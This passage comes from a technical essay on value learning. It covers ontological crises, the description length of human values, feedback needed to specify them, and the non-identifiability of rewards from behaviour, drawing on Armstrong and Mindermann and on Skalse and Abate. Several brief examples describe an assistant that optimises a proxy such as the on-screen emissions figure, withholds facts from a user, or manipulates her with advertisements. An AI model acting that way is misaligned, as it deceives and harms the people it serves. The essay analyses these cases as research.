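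AIXI's reward is part of its observations, so its objective is defined over them. Dewey's utility functions are defined over whole histories of actions and observations. But most human wishes concern states of the world, which the agent may never observe. Suppose one railway runs on hydropower and another on diesel, and nothing in the assistant's record of actions and observations distinguishes them. A utility function over observations or histories must give two trips with the same record the same score, though the traveller would care about the difference.

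A universal prior doesn't supply the missing world states, because its programs only have to produce the right observations. One program might produce booking records by simulating trains and power stations, while another produces the same records from statistical regularities and contains nothing that corresponds to a train. To apply an objective about trains, the agent would need to know which part of each program's working memory, if any, represents them. The prior weights programs by their length, which doesn't identify that part.

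### Ontological crises

The difficulty also arises for an agent that starts with a well-labelled model and then finds a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the model. The agent must then translate the goal before it can plan.

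He builds a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the expected utility of the old states it maps to. He also builds a map in the other direction, so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For instance, one can predict the result of a step in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, taking the step there and translating back. He chooses the maps that minimise the total Kullback-Leibler divergence between these translated predictions and each model's own, for both movements and sensor readings.

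He tested this on a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. The second column of the table below shows the best map from ten runs of a simple search, and the third shows the values this map gives the new cells when the goal is the right end. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

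| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the map gives the intuitive answer. The half value in the last column is harder to interpret. If the agent wanted the second cell because it contained a drinking fountain, the new middle cell either has the fountain or doesn't, and the structure of the two models doesn't determine which.

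By design, the method uses only structure and ignores labels, so it can't preserve distinctions that make no difference to prediction. Suppose an agent values an original painting at 1 and a perfect copy at 0, and its model gives both the same behaviour and appearance. A map that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't, so the goal has no definite translation.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes intractable for large models. He suggests that a designer could write the utility function for one comprehensible model and have the system translate it to every other model before the system is switched on. That may work for a handful of models, but a universal prior contains infinitely many programs, many of which have no finite list of states to map.

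### Objectives in another person's model

A learner of objectives must also translate from the person's model of the world into its own. The traveller avoids flying because of "the damage my trip does to the climate". This is a latent variable, which her model uses to explain the world but which she never observes directly. The assistant has to find the matching variable in its own model, and her bookings alone may not identify it.

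Suppose she believes that the night train is electric, and the assistant discovers that it burns diesel and emits more per passenger than the plane. Her bookings fit two hypotheses equally well: that she wants low actual emissions, and that she wants trips she believes to be clean. Until the discovery, the assistant would recommend the same trips under either hypothesis. Afterwards, an assistant with the first objective would tell her about the diesel, while one with the second would have a reason not to. Other variables in a person's model may have no counterpart in the assistant's, as when someone wants to honour an ancestor's spirit and the assistant's model contains no spirits.

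Objectives defined over observations, as in AIXI, need no translation when the model changes, because the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. He also mentions that the designer could assign utilities to some states of a single model and let the agent generalise to the rest. Under a universal prior, however, that generalisation depends on program length, and therefore again on the choice of language.

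The most thorough answer would put the translation inside each hypothesis, which would then consist of a program for the world, a pointer to the part of the program that the person cares about, and a utility function over that part. This covers every computable translation, so the right one has positive weight if it exists. But the pointer makes the hypothesis longer, and observations of the world that don't involve the person's behaviour give no evidence about where it should point. If locating "actual emissions" inside a complicated simulation takes 100 bits and locating "what appears on the screen" takes 40, the prior favours the objective about the screen by a factor of 2^60, other things being equal. A bias towards objectives about observations seems likely under most ordinary languages, because every program in the class has an output and many have no part that corresponds to emissions.

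## How complex human values are and how much feedback it takes to specify them

A universal prior gives an objective of K bits so little weight that the learner may need up to about K bits of evidence from feedback before assigning it high probability. The amount of feedback people must give therefore depends largely on the length of the true objective. The objective in the travel example was 30 bits long. Estimates for human values range from a handful of bits to several trillion, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure.

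### Which values, and how much computation

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a definite object, but researchers often leave "human values" undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

One candidate is the traveller's own ranking of every possible outcome. Another is whatever people share by nature, which would leave out her view of flying and everything else she learned from her surroundings. A third is what she would want if she knew more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) separates a choice from the wish behind it with the example of a man who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and takes that box, although in another sense he wanted box B. A description of his choices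 has to include his mistakes, while a description of his wishes needs a rule for correcting them, so the two generally differ in length.

The length of a program that specifies human values also depends on how much computation it may use. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on computation. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* points out that a few bits might then be enough, since very simple physical laws produced both people and the data about them. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes a hypothetical tiny program that re-runs evolution until it has created a hundred billion intelligent species, then picks one that resembles humanity. If the program numbered the species, picking one would take about 37 bits.

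Arbital excludes such programs because they would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings. It counts value as complex if no acceptable real-world method reliably finds a short specification that achieves enough of what people want. An exact universal prior includes the evolution program and might therefore give human values substantial weight, but no approximation that people could build would finish running that program. For a real learner, the length that matters is that of the shortest description it can use.

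### The case for a long description

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and he asks the device to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A safe request would have to cover her health, her state of mind, the fate of the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that some finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but it need not be short. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he argues that designers should therefore have an AI system learn human values in detail.

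Arbital makes the same case using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. It argues that the desire for freedom can't be reduced to the desire for happiness. A weak system that aimed only at happiness might promote freedom, but a powerful one would find a more direct method, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. If people object to that result, they value freedom separately, and its description adds to the total complexity of human values.

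The entry also argues that a clever formula is unlikely to compress the list, because most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. Fewer than one such string in 10^23 can be shortened by even ten bytes, because there are too few shorter programs. But human values are not a random string. Evolution and upbringing produced them, and both have regularities that a program could use. The counting argument is a reason to distrust any particular one-line theory of value, but it doesn't measure the length of the shortest description of human values.

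Length would matter less if a rough description were good enough. According to Arbital, it often isn't. A system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define a worthwhile life might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, if for example the missing bytes require that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes a case where a rough description would be enough. An alien with every human value, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with matter arranged for pleasure, would have complex values but want a simple future, so a short objective would serve it almost perfectly. Whether any human wish dominates the others in this way is an open question.

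All of this concerns objectives that designers write in advance. Arbital exempts "meta" solutions, in which the system learns from people. A universal prior over objectives is one such solution, and its code could be short because people supply the missing information as feedback.

### Bounds from biology and textbooks

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a forum post, derives an upper bound on their complexity from the human genome, which has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. The post adds the genomes of some food crops, basic biochemistry and facts about the climate. Given this information and unlimited computing power, a program could simulate whole societies and study what their members want. The post suggests that the bound could be ten or a hundred times too high, because much human DNA appears to do nothing.

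This bound covers only innate values, as the post acknowledges by excluding history and social context. A genome contains nothing about aviation, for example. The argument also omits the instructions the program would need to derive a utility function from the simulated people. If those instructions are to ask the people, the result is what they would say, including their mistakes.

The post gives a more practical estimate of how much a mildly superhuman system would have to know about people before they could trust it to cure cancer without doing terrible harm. The low estimate is about 10^8 bytes, based on the literature on zookeeping or parenting, and the high estimate is up to 10^12 bytes, based on a hundred thick textbooks on each of a hundred subjects.

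The post also expresses doubt that every byte is vital. Yudkowsky has compared values to a telephone number, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. The post argues in reply that parents hold many false beliefs about children and still raise them well, although a doctor who believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous however much else he knows. This is a fair description of people choosing among ordinary actions, but it is less reassuring about a system that optimises hard, because of Goodhart's law.

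### What a world model saves

Most of what those textbooks contain is information about the world, such as which substances are poisonous. A capable agent would learn it by observation anyway, so feedback about what people want doesn't have to supply it. Take a joint hypothesis that consists of a world model W and an objective U that refers to it. Its length is roughly

K(W) + K(U | W)

where K(U | W), the conditional complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs U when W is available as an input. Objectives that share a world model pay the same price for it, so K(W) cancels when the agent compares them. Feedback has to supply only the conditional part.

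In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made that part much smaller than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett claimed that people could now query a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person does, not that GPT-4 cared about human values. A commenter summarized this as the claim that a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good points to roughly human values, and Barnett accepted the summary.

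One critic replied that code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody would call it progress on alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and share its knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. In his view, complexity matters because designers have to get the target into the system's preferences, which is harder for a target of many bits than for a target of one. In May 2024, he added a note making the same point to his 2007 essay.

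Whether a short pointer helps depends on how the system acquires its objective. Nobody has shown that training a neural network, which adjusts its parameters in small steps, selects objectives by the length of their descriptions. For an agent with a universal prior, length determines an objective's starting weight, so Barnett's point applies more directly. A language model inside W raises the weight of every objective that a program can define by referring to the model.

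Unfortunately, the wrong objectives may also be easy to describe given the world model. One reply to Barnett said the question is which goal that performs well in training is simplest, given the world model. "What is good for the traveller", "what she would approve of" and "what the language model would call good" might all have short descriptions, and they agree about most trips. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, wanted evidence that a system's concern for people's preferences would survive much stronger optimisation and would not turn into a drive for approval.

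Prior knowledge still reduces the feedback needed, and developers already rely on this. Stephen McAleese, also commenting on the essay, noted that a reward model, the learned function that scores an AI system's answers, starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, with everything that model has learned. Human judgements then only have to select among distinctions the network can already make. Nobody has measured how many bits that selection takes.

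### Counting comparisons

A common form of feedback is the comparison, in which a person looks at two outcomes and says which she prefers. If the learner thinks both answers equally likely, and she never errs, her answer carries one bit. If she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, it carries

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

A learner therefore needs at least about 1.9 comparisons per bit of the objective. The table applies this minimum to the estimates above and to two illustrative lengths. One is 10,000 bits, about 200 words of plain text, for an objective that mostly refers to concepts in a good world model. The other is a million bits, about 20,000 words, for an objective that has to spell out much more.

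| Description | Bits | Ideal comparisons | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers into a world model (illustrative) | 10,000 | 19,000 | 52 hours |
| Longer description (illustrative) | 1 million | 1.9 million | 5,200 hours |
| Low textbook estimate | 800 million | 1.5 billion | 4.2 million hours |
| Human genome | 6 billion | 11 billion | 31 million hours |
| High textbook estimate | 8 trillion | 15 trillion | 42 billion hours |

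One person could answer 19,000 questions in a few weeks, and a modest team could answer 1.9 million. The textbook figures would require more answers than people could feasibly give, so a learner that needs that much information can't get it from comparisons.

These counts depend on favourable assumptions. The hypothesis class must contain the true objective, and the learner must know the error rate. The person's errors must be independent and equally frequent on every pair, though people err more when two options are close. If she errs 40 per cent of the time, an answer carries about 0.03 bits, and every count rises about eighteenfold. Each question must also divide the remaining probability evenly. When the learner is already 99 per cent sure which outcome she prefers, her answer is worth about 0.025 bits, a twentieth of the ideal. The counts are too high, however, if the learner can tolerate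 small errors in the objective it learns, because it then needs fewer bits.

Other kinds of feedback can carry more information than comparisons. Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains about one bit per letter. The sentence "I avoid flying because of the emissions" has 33 letters, so it could be worth up to about 60 ideal comparisons. To use it, the learner needs a model of what people mean, and a language model is a good starting point. Providing that starting point may be the most practical way language models reduce the amount of feedback needed to specify values.

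### A simpler rival

A learner can receive plenty of evidence in total and still be unable to distinguish the true objective from a particular rival. Suppose the traveller wants low actual emissions, and the rival objective is a low emissions figure on the booking screen. The rival's description is 100 bits shorter, so it starts with odds of about 10^30 to one in its favour. The two objectives rank outcomes differently in one in 1,000 random comparisons, when the figure on the screen is wrong.

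Where they agree, her answers leave the odds unchanged. Where they disagree, her answer multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 9 if it is correct, which happens 90 per cent of the time, and divides them by 9 if it is an error. On average, each disagreement supplies

0.9 × log₂ 9 − 0.1 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits

The true objective therefore needs about 39 disagreements to overcome its 100-bit deficit, which takes about 39,000 random comparisons, give or take several thousand by chance. After 10,000 comparisons, more than half the number needed to specify the 10,000-bit objective in the ideal case, the rival is still ahead by about 75 bits.

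More generally, a rival that is L bits shorter and disagrees with the truth on a fraction d of comparisons stays ahead for about L / (2.5 × d) comparisons. At one disagreement in a million, a 100-bit advantage lasts for about 39 million comparisons. The learner seems to do well throughout because it predicts 99.9 per cent of her preferences correctly, which is consistent with the theorem on total error. But an assistant that optimises for the screen figure will look for trips whose figure is too low, and random comparisons hardly ever include those trips.

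### Choosing the questions

The learner can avoid most of this delay by choosing its questions. It can search for pairs of outcomes that the two objectives rank differently, which takes computation but none of the traveller's time, and ask her only about those. About 39 questions then suffice instead of 39,000. Hypothetical questions can also cover outcomes that never occur in ordinary data. Arbital warns that labelled examples might leave 50 bytes (400 bits) of an objective ambiguous, enough to distinguish 2^400 candidates. A learner that can find the right questions might resolve this ambiguity in about 750 answers.

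At a 10 per cent error rate, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits however the questions are chosen, so specifying a 10,000-bit objective still takes at least about 19,000 comparisons. The person answering may also be less reliable on unusual pairs, and the pairs on which two good candidate objectives disagree are often unusual. If she errs on these pairs 40 per cent of the time, learning 100 bits about her objective takes at least about 3,400 questions.

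The learner must also find both candidates before it can compare them. An approximation that searches programs in order of length finds the rival first, and might have to try around 2^100 times as many programs before it reaches the true one. Until then, it has no way to find the questions that would show that the rival is wrong.

Even a learner that has found both objectives may have no reason to ask which one is intended. At odds of 10^30 to one in favour of the screen figure, Dewey's value learner would gain from asking only if the possible benefit were about 10^30 times the loss from asking. A designer who wants the learner to ask anyway has to add a rule, for example that it must ask about any two objectives that fit the data equally well but recommend different trips, whatever their prior odds.

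### Smoothness and structure

A designer could avoid program lengths and assume only that similar outcomes have similar values. Statisticians have worked out what this assumption costs. They use the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its error on the hardest function in a class. In 1982, Charles Stone proved that for functions of d features with β continuous derivatives, given n noisy ratings, the typical error shrinks no faster than about

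n^(−β / (2β + d))

If a function has two derivatives, halving the error in estimating it takes about six times as many ratings when there is one feature, about 4,100 times as many when there are 20, and about 4.5 × 10^15 times as many when there are 100. Any serious description of a trip has more than 20 features, and a description of a society has even more.

A universal prior does better in one respect, because its bound on the total squared error is proportional to K however many features there are. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound on the typical error. With smoothness alone, the function's behaviour in each region has to be learned separately. This is a strong argument for combining breadth with a preference for short programs, provided the true objective has a short enough description for the bound to matter.

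Structure offers another way to save feedback. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes a problem of generalisation: people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour ever reveals. Its author has never had occasion to flee a scorpion in his bedroom, and has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in his. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. According to the paper, an AI system could make such inferences too if it represented how one value depends on another. The value of an outcome o is then

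V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes to the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs. The paper's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that having flu counts −100 for her, that avoiding it counts 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 to her, with no value of its own. A system that knows she dislikes flu can predict that she will want the vaccine, and one that sees her get it can infer that she dislikes flu. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might simply record that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, which says nothing about flu.

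If a thousand of a person's values derive from ten basic ones, feedback has to establish only those ten, and the world model supplies most of the connections. A universal prior already favours objectives with this structure, because shared parts make a program shorter, but the learner still has to discover the structure from data. Building the structure into the prior reduces the data needed but excludes objectives that don't fit it. The system also has to know the person's beliefs. The paper mentions a smoker who wrongly thinks that smoking is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should serve the wish he has or the one he would have if he knew how harmful smoking is.

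The paper concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, which contradicts Arbital. But its formula still contains a term r(o) for whatever people value for its own sake, and Frankena's list suggests there are many such terms. Everyday evidence may not determine them. If freedom regularly makes people happier, for example, their choices fit both a positive r for freedom and an r of zero if all of freedom's value comes from happiness. Inferring values from such evidence is safest for disasters that would damage nearly everything people care about, the case the paper stresses, and weakest where a powerful system could deliver happiness without freedom.

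## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the objective

An objective is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Objectives are rarely identifiable from behaviour, and a broader hypothesis class can only make the problem worse. How much this matters depends on what the agent does with the objective it learns.

### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) models a source of data as a function that turns a reward function into something observable, such as a person's policy, the rule that gives her action in every situation. Data from that source can't distinguish between reward functions that produce the same observations. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those reward functions would lead the agent to do the same thing.

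Rescaling is harmless in this sense. If the travel assistant doubles every reward, or adds the same amount to each, the best trip stays the same. Shifting rewards in time can also leave the ranking of plans unchanged. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, and the assistant now gets 4.5 more for entering the station and 5 less for leaving it. Seen from home, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two changes cancel and the ranking stays the same. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping.

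The ambiguity is harmful when two motives explain the observed trips equally well but lead to different choices later, as comfort and low emissions do for the traveller. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted the extreme case in 2000, which is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh found that observing optimal behaviour in every possible environment would remove this kind of ambiguity, apart from rescaling.

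Few learners see more than a handful of environments, and even small changes between them can cause errors. Suppose the traveller's line runs on time 80 per cent of the time. A reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late averages 8. A reward of 7.5 for arriving on time and 10 for arriving late also averages 8, so the two predict the same bookings. On a line that runs late half the time, the first reward averages 5 and the second 8.75. An assistant that learned the second reward would therefore move her to the less punctual line.

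Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They find that after any change in these probabilities, however small, every group of indistinguishable rewards contains two at distance 1.

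Within a single environment, a person's mistakes help the learner. If she always takes the better option, her choices reveal only which option is better. If she errs more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of her errors also reveals how far apart they are. The usual model of such errors, Boltzmann rationality, makes the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its value. If a person behaves exactly this way, unlimited data on her choices reveal how her reward function ranks every policy in that environment, which perfectly rational behaviour generally doesn't reveal. The benefit depends on having the right model of her errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that a slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

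### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that the learner knows, or thinks it knows, how the person's wants lead to her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what happens when the learner must also infer this. They call the map from a person's reward function to her behaviour, including her biases, her planner. Their results are directly relevant to a universal prior over pairs of an objective and a model of the person, because it is in effect a prior over pairs of a reward function and a planner.

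The learner is assumed to know the environment and the person's entire policy π already, so observing her for longer would teach it nothing. It must find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π, and any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy.

For any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs that policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything a person does.

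Suppose the traveller books either by day or late at night, and chooses between a train and a flight each time. She has four possible policies. If each option in each situation has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, planners. Now the assistant learns that she books trains by day and flights at night. For each of the 16 reward functions, a quarter of the planners produce that policy. If all pairs of planner and reward function started out equally probable, the 16 reward functions are still equally probable, even though the assistant knows everything she will ever do. An earlier no-free-lunch theorem about corrupted rewards implies that, whatever the assistant then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

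Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem of inferring an objective from behaviour to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, so calculating it requires a prior over planners.

### Five explanations of the same bookings

Equal weights are crude, and theorists usually avoid no-free-lunch results by giving simpler hypotheses more weight. That may not be enough here. Suppose the booking site lists a flight first at night, and five pairs all lead to booking trains by day and flights at night.

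| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant with this reward would book |
|---|---|---|
| Best option by day, top of the list at night | 1 for a train, 0 for a flight | Always a train |
| Worst option by day, top of the list at night | −1 for a train, 0 for a flight | Always a flight |
| Her actual policy, whatever the reward (indifferent) | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Option with the highest immediate reward (greedy) | 1 for what she books, 0 for the alternative | Trains by day, flights at night |
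| Option with the lowest immediate reward (anti-greedy) | −1 for what she books, 0 for the alternative | Flights by day, trains at night |

The first pair is the explanation most of her friends would give. She prefers trains, but when she is tired she clicks on whatever comes first. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair "reasonable", meaning that it agrees with human judgements about when people are being irrational.

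They call the last three pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner contains the whole policy, so the reward can be zero everywhere, and an assistant that believed this pair would conclude that she wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the reward contains the whole policy, so she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including the tired click at midnight. In the anti-greedy pair, she fails at every step, so an assistant that wanted to help her would do the opposite of whatever she does.

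### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

The proof relies on the fact that any compatible pair can be turned into a degenerate one in a few short steps. Applying the planner p to the reward R in a compatible pair (p, R) gives the policy π. A planner that ignores its input and always returns π, paired with the zero reward, forms the indifferent pair. The greedy planner, paired with a reward of 1 for following π and 0 otherwise, forms the greedy pair. Reversing the signs of that planner and that reward gives the anti-greedy pair. Each step is a short piece of code. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop and a comparison.

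Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these constructions, applied to any pair, increases its Kolmogorov complexity by more than c bits. Now apply the constructions to the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. In a c-reasonable language,

K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three are therefore within c bits of the shortest explanation of her behaviour.

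Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward is also a permitted construction. The reversed planner treats every reward as its opposite, so the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Reversing both again restores the original pair, so the complexities of a pair and its reversal differ by at most c bits. In the table, the traveller who prefers trains and slips at night has a counterpart who prefers flights and picks the worse option every day.

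No booking can change the odds between these two rewards, since both fit her entire policy, so the odds stay at the ratio set by the program lengths, at most 2^c to one. If the train-lover's reward has probability w and its exact opposite has probability 1 − w, their probability-weighted average is (2w − 1) times the train-lover's reward. An assistant that considered only these two would therefore book trains if w was above one half and flights if it was below. Even a one-bit difference in how the language encodes "best" and "worst" could decide which it books.

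Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the language. In a language that encodes the reasonable pair as a single 0, the degenerate pairs are far from the minimum. But a designer would already have to know the reasonable pair to build such a language.

Penalising running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair can also avoid the penalty, even though its planner would ordinarily run the policy once for each option it compares. A planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise that it wraps the policy, and run the policy only once. Limiting the length of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair puts nearly all its complexity in one of the two. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, excludes the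 three standard pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a traveller who is indifferent by day and greedy at night.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem bounds the complexity of the degenerate pairs but not that of the reasonable pair. A learner with a universal prior would strongly favour the reasonable pair if it were 20 bits shorter than each of the degenerate ones, and would give it almost no probability if it were 100 bits longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair's complexity is not close to the minimum.

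Part of their case is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, because a planner and a reward function together determine how far every choice falls short of the best one. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because under them people either never err or err by the same amount every time.

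People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that even someone who knew a person's policy perfectly would need more information to find the reasonable pair. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A pair that matches someone's judgements therefore contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann add, as an indication rather than a proof, that philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts wants from behaviour.

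### The reply that Occam's razor may suffice

In 2019, a critic argued online that none of this evidence supports the conjecture. Perhaps the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Suppose the traveller's brain does combine a set of wants with a way of planning, and the shortest program for her bookings does the same, with 9,000 bits for the wants and 1,000 for the planning. Any program for a degenerate pair must also produce her policy, so it needs the same 10,000 bits plus the wrapping. A search from shortest to longest would then reach the reasonable pair first. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the degenerate pairs are not much longer.

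The critic granted that a reasonable pair is complicated, but pointed out that what matters is whether something shorter produces the same behaviour. A pair that contains information the policy lacks is not necessarily more complex than the policy. The shortest program that prints a table of eclipses probably includes a law of gravity, although the table does not contain one. The critic also thought the argument would prove too much. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

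One of the paper's two authors conceded in reply that the proof about degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim about the reasonable pair. But he thought ruling out the three standard pairs would achieve little, because it takes only about two bits and other pairs that are almost as degenerate would replace them. Another participant said he would be astonished if people had a single reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. If many decompositions have similar lengths, there is little reason to expect the right one to be the shortest.

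The physics comparison also breaks down. A physicist who wants predictions uses the law and the starting state together, so two errors that cancel do no harm, but the assistant discards the planner and acts on the reward alone. This matters for the reversed pair, which the critic's hypothesis does little to rule out. If the traveller's brain compares options by some internal quantity and picks the largest, the same computation can count as maximising a benefit or, with the signs changed, as maximising a cost. Simplicity may still be enough, but anyone who claims so has to explain why the intended reading would be shorter.

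The critic also raised a harder case. A man says he cares about the poor, but he donates little, does it conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. He might want to help and make a series of mistakes, or he might want to look generous, which is a much shorter explanation. Favouring the shorter explanation would misjudge him if he sincerely wants to help and is bad at it, though it would be correct if he only wants to look generous. The critic expected better theories of the brain to describe many components, with no natural division into planner and reward. People would then have to debate which parts an AI system should serve and which it should try to surpass.

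### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the learner normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that it can't deduce from observations. They argue that a modest set might be enough because people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and often agree. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later post, distinguishes this way of seeing people from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer attributes beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it. Judging people's preferences instead aims to find out what they prefer so that someone can satisfy it, and simplicity is a poor guide to that.

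For the traveller, one such assumption might be that if she regrets a booking the next morning, the booking was a mistake. Her regret is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner reproduces her complaint just as it reproduces her click. The regret is evidence about her reward only if the prior gives less weight to pairs of planner and reward in which people regret getting what they wanted. The same is true of anything she says or writes, so a learner that reads her diary still needs an assumption about how the things she writes there relate to what she wants.

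Examining how a person reaches a decision may help reveal their objective. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been playing as if he does. She calls. She may want money and think her cards make it very likely that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence persuades her that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice is a program, someone can read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when they are good or bad. But this works only if a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Scientists studying a human brain also need assumptions to establish which activity represents what.

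A designer could also assume that people are roughly rational and let the learner adjust from there. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical challenges. The reversed pair is easier to exclude, since assuming that people get what they want more often than its opposite would be enough.

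Without assumptions of this kind, the learner can't tell persuasion from manipulation. Suppose the assistant shows the traveller advertisements until she books only one hotel chain. She may be rational and now love the chain, or her wants may be unchanged and the advertisements may have overridden her judgement. Her behaviour fits both hypotheses equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the two using regret, the gap between what she gets and the best she could have got. If her new behaviour has high regret under her reward function, the assistant has overridden her. But applying this test requires knowing her reward function, which her bookings don't reveal.

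### Why breadth adds to the ambiguity

Skalse and Abate prove that restricting the set of candidate rewards never makes the data more ambiguous. If the data are sufficient for some purpose when all rewards are possible, they are still sufficient when only some are. Shrinking the set also can't increase the largest difference between rewards that the data can't distinguish. Adding candidates therefore never makes the data more decisive, and may make them less so.

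If the assistant assumes that the traveller always books the option she strictly prefers, only one of the 16 reward functions fits her booking trains by day and flights at night. If it also allows that she might always book the option she likes less, two fit. If it allows every planner, all 16 fit. Adding models of the person, without adding any reward functions, has taken the assistant from knowing what she wants to knowing nothing about it.

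Limiting the rewards can also help. Skalse and colleagues point out that if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, the learner can no longer move value between arriving on time and arriving late, which caused the problem on the unpunctual line. But this restriction excludes the objective of a traveller who cares about arriving late, unless the assistant's list of situations includes a late arrival.

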